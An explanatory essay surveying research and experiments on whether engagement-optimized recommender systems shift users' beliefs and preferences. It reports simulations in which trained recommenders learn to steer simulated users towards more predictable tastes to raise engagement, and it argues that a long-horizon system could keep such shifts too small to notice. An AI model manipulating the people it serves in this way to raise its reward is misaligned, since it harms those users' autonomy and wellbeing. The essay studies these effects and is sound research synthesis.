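# Does optimizing for engagement change users? Recommender systems and shifts in preferences

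## The question and what would count as an answer

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's "For You" page and Google News all depend on one. Large platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, and most of these systems choose from it largely by predicting engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time that a platform records. The worry is that months or years of these selections may change what people like, believe and do, as well as matching them with things they already like.

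In their essay "Is optimizing for engagement changing us?", Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani asked whether systems that optimize for engagement change their users' beliefs, habits and preferences. The essay is part of Understanding Recommenders, a series the three wrote in 2022 and 2023. Thorburn was then a doctoral student at King's College London, Stray a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bengani a senior research fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They wrote for people in policy and civil society who might have no technical training, as Thorburn told STAI CDT (2023), the doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI.

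### How predicted engagement becomes a feed

The large platforms keep their algorithms private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common design pieced together from company blogs, academic papers and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes prohibited items. Candidate generation then narrows the remainder, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. A ranking stage scores each candidate, and a final stage adjusts the order so that, for example, a single news story does not fill the screen.

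Engagement enters at the ranking stage. Models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this user will like, comment on or share this item, and the system adds up the estimates with a weight on each:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

"Optimizing for engagement" means ranking with a formula that includes terms of this kind. Real formulas have more of them, along with penalties for things like low-quality news, and no large platform ranks on engagement alone. This design was still in use in January 2026, when the social network X published its ranking code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* listed fifteen actions that the model predicts for each post, from replies and reposts to blocks and reports.

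How posts rank depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan reports that Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare as thirty likes, and that the company cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare, while another has a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare. If a like is worth 1, the first post scores 0.4 under the 2018 weight and the second scores 0.2. Under the 2020 weight, the first post's score falls to 0.115, so the second ranks higher.

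Engagement helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment, Narayanan argues, because every post in the feed produces an immediate record of whether the user responded. A company may care about revenue, whether people come back next year, or perhaps civic life, but those goals don't help with that decision. Engagement data is also plentiful. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches instead of thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Even public-interest broadcasters such as the BBC rely on engagement, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*.

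*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, defines engagement as a set of user behaviours that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. The correlation can fail, as it did at YouTube, which ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012. Creators responded with misleading and sexualized thumbnails, so the company switched to watch time.

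### Russell's claim, and a request for evidence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that the best way for a system to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to supply what the user already likes. The more predictable users are, the easier it is to show them items they will click. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so maximizing clicks would push users towards extremes even if nobody intended it.

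In an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff asked what evidence there was that this was already happening. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but thought that making a person more predictable is hard and that any gain from it would probably be too small to notice next to random noise and the larger, simpler gain from showing people what they already want to click. According to Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. Signals that noisy would make it hard for any algorithm to exploit a slow change in someone's tastes, but such low rates also leave a lot of room for improvement if users did become more predictable.

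The replies offered a rival explanation in which the system has no strategy. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and perhaps they become more extreme as a by-product. To distinguish the two explanations, one commenter proposed asking whether training would still favour the same system if extreme content did *not* make people more predictable, and guessed that it would. Another pointed out that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning, which can reward software for results several steps ahead, to decide when to send notifications. Software trained that way could, at least in theory, get more reward by changing its users, but it was unclear from the published paper whether planning ahead had mattered.

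In Senate testimony in July 2023, Russell cited "theoretical analysis and simulations" as support for the claim and blamed the platforms' secrecy for the lack of large experiments (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). The simulations include one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote with Carroll, Dragan and others.

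The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that feeds affect the people who read them. The second is that optimizing for engagement causes the effect. This is a separate claim because a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, may also change its readers. Russell goes further and claims that the system itself gains by making users easier to satisfy or predict.

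### Behaviour, habit, belief and preference

"Changing people" is also vague about what changes. Suppose someone who used to watch one chess video a week now watches ten. The platform's log records the change in behaviour, but it would look the same under any of four explanations. The feed may simply offer chess more often. The person may open the app out of habit. Their beliefs may have changed, for example if they learned that a good chess channel exists or came to think the game worth studying. Or their preferences may have changed, so that they now value chess more relative to other things. A preference shift is induced if the recommender system caused it.

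Freitas-Groff drew part of this distinction in 2021. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to predict, but it does so by giving them information, and their preferences may not have changed. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, doubted that the distinction would hold and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. The objection is fair because, with political content in particular, people often form new beliefs and new preferences together.

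Habits are a different difficulty because they can persist against a person's wishes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites a 2021 study by Allcott and colleagues in which people who gave up social media for a time, or who could set limits on their future screen time, used it less afterwards. That pattern suggests habit and weak self-control, but it doesn't show that personalized ranking is a cause. The paper also notes that other researchers have found broadcast television addictive in the same sense.

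The revealed preference assumption in economics is that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates how it can fail. A party guest finishes a bowl of chips, and the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. The host observed the behaviour accurately but got the preference wrong, because what the guest wanted in the moment conflicted with what the guest wanted on reflection. The assumption can also fail because people reply to a post that angers them, or click on one only to find out what it is, as *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out.

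So researchers can't infer a change in preference from a change in clicks alone, since either can change without the other. Induced shifts in preference also aren't always harmful. Someone may be glad to have acquired a taste for opera from a music service. Causal analysis of behaviour can't determine which shifts are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that to do this, researchers have to learn about people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. A guilty pleasure, for example, is a taste that a person would rather not have.

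### The feedback loop

Most public discussion of these effects has used the metaphors of the filter bubble, the echo chamber and the rabbit hole, which all describe people whose sources of information have narrowed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani proposed dropping these metaphors as research frameworks in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (April 2023). Studies had defined a filter bubble as anything from a shortage of opposing news sites in someone's browsing to the average political slant of YouTube's recommendations, so their results could not be compared.

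The proposed alternative is a feedback loop with three variables: what a user engages with, what the system shows, and what the user thinks. A user engages more with some kinds of content, and the system, which is optimized at least partly for engagement, shows more of them. The user's beliefs and preferences move towards what the feed contains, the user becomes choosier, and the cycle repeats. The loop eventually settles because platforms diversify their feeds, people have limited time, and friends and family also influence them. How far a person moves before then is an open empirical question.

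The link from engagement to what the system shows is the least surprising, since engineers build the software partly to respond to engagement. When researchers programmed bots to watch particular kinds of video on YouTube and TikTok, the platforms showed the bots more of the same. The strength of the effect is less certain because bots choose videos more uniformly than people do. Results from a bot that always clicks on the most partisan video can greatly overstate how much extreme material a real person would see.

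Most of the evidence on whether the content users see changes what they think came from advertising and older media. Non-personalized political advertising has a small effect on how people intend to vote, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how they do vote. Facebook ran the two largest experiments on a social platform. In one, a message pinned to the top of the feed raised voter turnout. In the other, altering the emotional tone of people's feeds changed the tone of their own posts. Neither experiment compared ranking by engagement with any other kind of ranking, and both inferred what people thought or felt from what they did.

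Users' opinions may affect what they engage with. Psychologists call the tendency to choose agreeable information selective exposure. A correlation between opinions and clicks is easy to find, but a proper test of causation would require researchers to change people's minds and then watch what they click, which is difficult and may be unethical. Experimenters have therefore tended to vary something else, such as whether like counts are visible. On average, the tendency looks weak. People seek out views they share more than they avoid views they reject, and one study found that visitors to sites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as Yahoo News visitors to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. These visitors aren't necessarily open-minded, since they may choose the articles they agree with or follow a link that a fellow partisan posted to mock the piece.

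Stray and colleagues concluded that each of the three links probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small, inconsistent and dependent on context. They did not conclude that the whole loop exists. Each group of researchers had measured engagement, exposure and opinion differently, so nobody could combine the findings to trace the loop from start to finish. A DeepMind study covered the whole loop, but only in simulation.

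They also observed that the algorithm sets only the link from engagement to what the system shows. Human psychology and interacting social factors govern the other two links. That limits how much a recommender system alone can be blamed and how much a redesign could achieve, particularly since creators adjust what they make whenever the ranking changes.

Small average effects seem hard to reconcile with the scale of public concern and the fact that people form their views from the information they encounter. The paper suggests two possible explanations. Effects may be negligible for most people but large for a few, which an average would hide. Or a single item may have almost no effect, while repeated exposure to the same themes over years has a large one that a short experiment would miss.

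### The study they proposed

Their remedy was to measure all three variables consistently and to test all three links by experiment on real users. Their example is a video platform that people suspect of pushing viewers towards violent extremism. Researchers would first build a classifier to score how extreme any video is. They would measure engagement as the probability that a user watches at least two minutes of a video, given its extremity and its position in the feed. They would measure exposure as the average extremity of the videos recommended, and what users think with a survey such as the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale.

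Three experiments would follow. In the first, a browser extension would engage with extreme videos in the background, in addition to what the user watched, to test how the recommendations respond. In the second, researchers would add more extreme or less extreme videos to people's feeds and survey them before and after. Deliberately radicalizing volunteers is hard to defend, so the authors suggested perhaps adding only videos milder than the usual feed. In the third, researchers would follow those same users, now presumably less sympathetic to violence, and record whether their engagement had also changed.

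This design would trace the loop but not show what drives it. To show that optimizing for engagement causes the effect, researchers would also have to compare an engagement-based feed with one ordered by some other rule, as experiments on X, Bluesky and other platforms have since done. Under the proposal, each part would run for perhaps six months, with enough participants to detect large effects in small groups. That length is practical because users in some experiments have taken three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, as *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) noted later the same month.

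## Theory and simulation: when changing preferences pays

A company might score its recommender system on how well it predicts the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that this score can rise because the predictions get better or because the users become easier to predict. Training rewards the higher score in both cases, so Russell's claim can hold even if nobody intends to change users.

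### Why the horizon matters

Some preferences lead to more engagement than others, and not only because they make people more predictable. A platform may have far more football videos than chess videos, so football fans rarely run out of things to watch. People with one strong taste may also engage more than people with several mild ones. A system that maximizes engagement would get more engagement if its users moved towards preferences like these.

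Changing users' preferences can take time and reduce engagement at first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them once a feed had converted him. The system's reward is −100 for the first conspiracy item, which Bob hates, and +100 for each later one, because by then he has been converted. A myopic recommender, which maximizes engagement with the next item only, would never show him the first one. A long-horizon recommender maximizes total engagement over many future steps, and converting Bob increases that total when it covers three or more steps.

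The same paper proves a general version. Suppose a user can have one of two sets of preferences, and the change from the first to the second is permanent. If long-run average engagement is higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, then causing the change is optimal for any system with a long enough horizon, even if it lowers engagement at first. But the theorem applies only if the system can reliably cause the change, which sceptics such as Freitas-Groff doubt.

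Even when a strategy is optimal, training may not find it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a simple simulation of media recommendation in which training did. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences.

### Myopic systems can shift users too

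A myopic recommender gains nothing from changing its users, but it can still change them through the feedback loop, as a by-product of showing them what they click. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately but later leaves people disillusioned with the platform's recommendations. A longer horizon would help here because the system would count the later loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

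Keeping a system myopic can also be hard. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site on which showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, so some drift was inevitable. They first trained simple recommenders only to predict the next click. Then they ran 20 of them in parallel and, every 10 steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Users' interests now drifted faster and further, even though each recommender was still learning only from the next click. The selection acted over a longer period and favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Companies also compare versions of an algorithm and keep the best one, but the study did not test whether that has the same effect.

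Platforms want long-term engagement, but some pursue it by simpler means than planning many steps ahead. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranking model at Netflix that learns to favour the kinds of short-term engagement that were associated with good long-term outcomes in past data. The Netflix team considers this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest tested a related method on live users, with signals from their later engagement as a proxy for whether they keep coming back. Methods like these don't plan a sequence of recommendations to convert someone like Bob, but they could still favour items that change people's tastes if such items tended to come before heavier use in the past.

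### Forecasting a shift before it happens

The 2022 simulation study that Russell co-wrote tried to make these shifts measurable. Carroll and colleagues wanted a company to be able to estimate, before it launches a new recommender, how that recommender would change people's preferences. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the item the user picks as a vector xₜ. Engagement is the product of the two:

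engagement = uₜ · xₜ

In the tests, both vectors have length 1, so engagement is 1 when an item matches the user's taste exactly, 0 when it is unrelated, and −1 when it is the opposite.

A platform can see the lists it showed and the items people picked, but it can't see preferences, so the link between preferences and choices has to be assumed. In this model, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to how common the item is in the list, multiplied by e^(β × engagement). A higher β means a more predictable user. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of items that match the user's taste and items that are its opposite. With β = 1, the user picks a match 88% of the time, and average engagement is 0.76. With β = 4, the user almost always picks a match, and the average is above 0.99. Both users like the matching items equally, but the more predictable one gives the platform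 more engagement.

Given this rule, a neural network learns from past lists and choices to estimate the user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through the choice rule, reproduce what people picked. To simulate a new recommender, the network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender produces a list, and the choice rule generates a pick. The pick is added to the user's history, which the network uses for its next estimate, and the cycle repeats. The average of many such runs is a forecast of how preferences would change. Since the old recommender may already have changed the people in the data, another network is trained to work backwards to the preferences they started with.

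### Whose preferences should count?

A forecast of change doesn't reveal whether the change is bad. The authors don't try to define a bad shift. They choose some "safe shifts", courses of preferences that they trust enough to serve as a baseline, and flag whatever departs from them. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the way the user's preferences would have developed under random recommendations. If bₜ stands for the baseline preferences at step t, the distance between the actual course of preferences and the baseline is the expected value of

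D = Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ)

This is the engagement with the items that the user picked, minus what those same items would have scored under the baseline preferences.

Suppose a user starts with preferences (1,0), where the first number is the taste for chess and the second the taste for football. After some months on the platform, the user's preferences are (0,1), and the user picks a football video, also represented as (0,1). The video scores 1 by the user's current preferences and 0 by the initial ones, so the distance for that step is 1. But suppose the user would have drifted to (0.6, 0.8) under random recommendations. The video scores 0.8 by those preferences, so the distance is only 0.2. The user, the video and the change in taste are the same in both calculations, so the distance depends on which preferences are used as the baseline.

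D can also be negative, which is odd for a distance. If the same user, now at (0,1), picks a chess video, the video scores 0 by current preferences and 1 by the initial ones, so D is −1. The formula measures how well the chosen items would have suited the user's baseline preferences and doesn't directly measure how far those preferences have changed.

The authors then train recommenders to maximize engagement minus a penalty for each distance:

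total engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set how heavily each distance counts. If nₜ stands for the natural preferences, multiplying this out gives, for each step,

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(xₜ · uₜ) + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)

So a penalized recommender favors items that would suit three versions of the user: the current one, the original one, and the one a random feed would have produced. The experiments weighted all three equally.

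### What happened to the simulated users

The simulation generated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used to train the networks and 2,500 to check them. It represented each taste as an angle on a circle. Users started around 130° and were designed to be more predictable near two other points, with β = 1 at 80° and β = 4 at 270°. They moved towards tastes they expected the coming feed to satisfy, and they expected that feed to resemble the current one.

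Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them the other way, towards 270°, where they were most predictable. The myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly. The table gives total engagement with the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Chosen items scored by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
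|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced the most engagement (7.49), but the items users chose had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences (−0.08). With the penalty, long-horizon training scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences.

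Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would call slight, and it leaves the penalized system with less engagement than even the plain myopic one. The penalized system's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the system was trained to maximize that sum.

Those figures come from a best case that used the true rules governing the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the learned model. A long-horizon recommender trained on that model with the penalty reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. The learned model worked less well for measuring harm. For the unpenalized system in the table, it estimated the gap between engagement by current and by initial preferences at 4.30, when the true gap was 7.57. It ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the shift by more than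 two-fifths.

### How far the simulation supports the claim

The simulation shows that ordinary training can find and use an opportunity to shift preferences. It can't show that such opportunities exist on real platforms, because this one was built into the simulation, with the attractor placed at 270° and a chosen increase in how predictable users would be when they reached it. Long-horizon training beat myopic training by 31% on engagement, but the size of that gain follows from those settings, so it doesn't settle Freitas-Groff's doubt that the gain would be noticeable. The simulated users also had to pick something from every list and could not leave. The paper acknowledges that the setting was chosen so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

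The assumed choice rule is another weakness. If it is wrong, the estimates of preferences will be wrong, and different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices. The paper argues that the problem looks too hard to solve without such an assumption, and that earlier simulations assumed far more, namely the complete rules by which preferences change. In its tests, the method still worked about as well as exact calculation when the choice rule was mildly incorrect. Larger errors reduced performance more, but they also made the model worse at predicting choices, which a company could observe and use to improve the rule.

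Random recommendations are a doubtful model of life without influence. Someone without a personalized feed still has friends, newspapers and a search box, and doesn't watch a random sample of everything on YouTube. Even in the simulation, the random feed moved most people towards 80°. The paper uses it as a rough approximation of an ideal that nobody can observe, in which a person has access to all content and full control over how their tastes develop. A random feed at least removes the recommender's own steering. The baselines are also meant to be cautious, flagging shifts for a closer look, and the paper accepts that they will sometimes flag harmless ones.

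The 2024 paper, which shares three of its authors with the earlier one, examined the baselines again and found more problems. A system that serves people's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using it, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to draw him back to them if he loses interest. Using natural shifts as the baseline avoids some of this, but it rules out helping people become better than they would have been anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that in some cases the best action was to do nothing. One of their own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, and no influence on Bob meets that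 condition.

### Regret without a change in preference

People can also end up with a feed they regret when their preferences have stayed the same. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose party guest kept eating chips, turned that example into a mathematical model. Each user has an impulsive side that wants one more item and a reflective side whose preferences count as the person's real ones. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The impulsive side carries the person on to the next item with probability p, which the authors call moreishness, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. This gives

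expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the period when the person is still interested, and the second covers the time they spend scrolling after that.

Let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness, people view 10 items on average and gain 5. If the platform switches to content with p = 0.8, they view 14 items and gain only 1. At p = 5/6 they view 15 and gain nothing. Beyond that point a visit would leave them worse off on average, so the reflective side stops visiting and engagement falls from 15 to zero. A platform tracking session length would see it rise steadily until people suddenly stopped visiting.

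A longer session can also mean that users are better off. If the platform had instead found content that held their real interest for longer, with no moreishness, they could also have viewed 14 items, but they would have gained 7 rather than 1. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from session length alone. The model's platform aims only to make its users happy, but it can still make them worse off because it makes the party host's mistake.

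This is also a problem for Carroll and colleagues' approach. Under their choice rule, impulsive picks would count as evidence of preference, and a penalty on preference changes would have no effect if preferences don't change. The Kleinberg model is limited too, because it assumes that people can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them, and that past use doesn't affect how much they enjoy or crave later items. It therefore leaves out much of what people mean by addiction.

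### Users who push back

All the models so far treat users as fairly passive, apart from the option to quit in Kleinberg's. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice that a feed is changing them and cut back. In this model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended item. If the user skips an item, the average leaves it out, so their opinion drifts back towards the original.

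In the numerical example, the weights are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55. Someone who starts at −1 and always clicks on items at +1 reaches 0.1 after one click and settles at 0.375, on the other side of the issue. Someone who gradually stops clicking returns to −1 but gets nothing more from the platform. A third person reviews their opinion after each round of eight items and, if it has moved by 0.1 or more, clicks on three fewer items in the next round. This person ends up clicking on two items per round and finishes each round very close to −1. They do best of the three when enjoying content and keeping one's opinion count equally, as they do in the example. People who care much more about the content would do at least as well by clicking on everything.

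The result depends on generous assumptions. People in the model know their original opinion, can measure how far they have moved from it, and recover simply by looking away. Their opinions also shift and recover implausibly easily. The person who clicks on two of every eight items swings from −1 to about 0.3 and back in every round.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a follow-up paper, is less encouraging. In its model, people click with some probability, reduce that probability whenever their opinion has moved too far, and never raise it again. If constant clicking would take them past their limit, the probability eventually falls to zero, so the comfortable compromise of the first model disappears. Quitting doesn't fully protect them, because friends who still use the platform pass on its influence.

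Neither paper's platform adjusts its recommendations as opinions shift. A long-horizon recommender would lose clicks whenever users noticed a shift and used the platform less, so it would have an incentive to keep each shift too small to notice.

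## Experiments that ask users what they think

Simulated users can only follow the rules their designers give them. To find out how real people respond, researchers have randomly assigned users to different feeds and surveyed them days or months later. These experiments mostly test the second link of the feedback loop, from what the system shows to what the user thinks.

Nearly all the questions are about politics. Many studies measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, typically by asking for ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Others ask about current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. A feed may change people's answers to these questions without changing their preferences over content, because someone can change their mind about the war and still enjoy the same accounts. Someone can also acquire a taste for angry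 posts without changing any opinion.

### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reported that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that limited reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also found no effect on polarization.

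However, the comparison group may not have had a typical feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the amount of misinformation. Most participants had also presumably used an algorithmic feed for years, so removing it for the length of a study might not undo whatever effects it had already had on them.

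In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Liu and colleagues (2025) added slanted recommendations to a site that resembled YouTube. They found that short exposure had limited effects on political attitudes. Because participants used an unfamiliar site only briefly, the experiments are a weak test of what years of use might do.

Ranking seems able to affect factual beliefs. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, one algorithm improved people's factual judgments compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. A "bridging" algorithm, which favours material that appeals to people on both sides of a divide, sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer to agreement.

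### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, without involving X, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% on the chronological one. About half of each group were assigned to switch.

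Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching on the algorithmic feed moved an index of their opinions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be quite small. These users also became more engaged with X.

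Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because more people started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206). Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarization. The conservative shift appears to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views barely changed. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

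The raw averages for all four groups show the pattern more clearly.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
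| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On every measure, the people who stayed on the chronological feed are the least conservative group, and the other three are fairly similar. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm changes people and the change lasts after they leave it.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%, respectively.

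People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. They still follow these accounts when they switch the algorithm off. To isolate the effect of the new follows, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the algorithmic one. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the experiment. Only a few hundred people ran the extension at the end, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

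This is part of a feedback loop, because the feed affects whom people follow and their follows then affect the feed. Following an account is also the study's closest measure of a preference over content. But these users may always have liked conservative activists and not known about these particular ones.

### Lasting effects or different users?

The two switches may also have had such different effects because the users on each feed differed to begin with. The 24% on the chronological feed had all actively rejected the default. They were slightly older than the rest, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and they used X more often and more for hard news.

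Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used background characteristics to predict who would start on the chronological feed. The effects differed according to the feed people had actually been using, but not significantly according to this prediction. The measured differences therefore don't explain the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured ones could. For example, people with a strong desire for control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to what an algorithm shows them.

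The idea that early exposure has lasting effects also has a problem, because many of the chronological users had probably already spent time on the algorithmic feed, which Twitter introduced in 2016. If that exposure had a lasting effect, switching the algorithm back on should have changed them less. Perhaps the earlier effect had faded, or the algorithm had changed. A direct test would turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. For now, there is stronger evidence that people keep the accounts they follow than that they keep the opinions.

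The experiment also doesn't show that optimizing for engagement caused the shift, because it tested all the features of X's algorithm together. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes on average (13,212 against 2,781), but the algorithm also brings in posts from accounts that people don't follow and shows fewer posts from news organizations. It may reflect the preferences of Elon Musk too, who had owned the company for more than six months by the time of the experiment, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before his takeover.

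### Building the engagement feed from scratch

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can decide what an algorithm rewards. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election.

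One feed was chronological. The engagement-based feed took the most popular posts of the past day and week and selected those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The third, called "diversified extremity", was also optimized for engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times in a day, and higher if they were constructive.

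Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of optimizing for engagement, because the researchers knew what each feed was optimized for and no company could change the rules halfway through. It tests both the first and second links of the loop by measuring what engagement-based ranking selects and what people think after seeing it. But the engagement feed was a simple imitation of a commercial one. It didn't plan ahead or learn to change its users, so the experiment can't test Russell's claim that systems gain by making people more predictable.

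The clearest effects were on content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school publication Kellogg Insight, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one.

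The feeds also affected perceived norms, or what people believe others find acceptable. The weekly survey asked users how appropriate they thought it was to post toxic political content, and how appropriate they thought other people on Bluesky found it, so the researchers could compare the guesses with users' stated views. Users of the engagement-based feed guessed less accurately, and the direction of their error was unexpected. According to Kellogg Insight, they saw more toxic posts but underestimated how tolerant others were of them. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract arguments, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users overestimated others' tolerance, but it also says the direction was unexpected, which is consistent only with Kellogg Insight's account.

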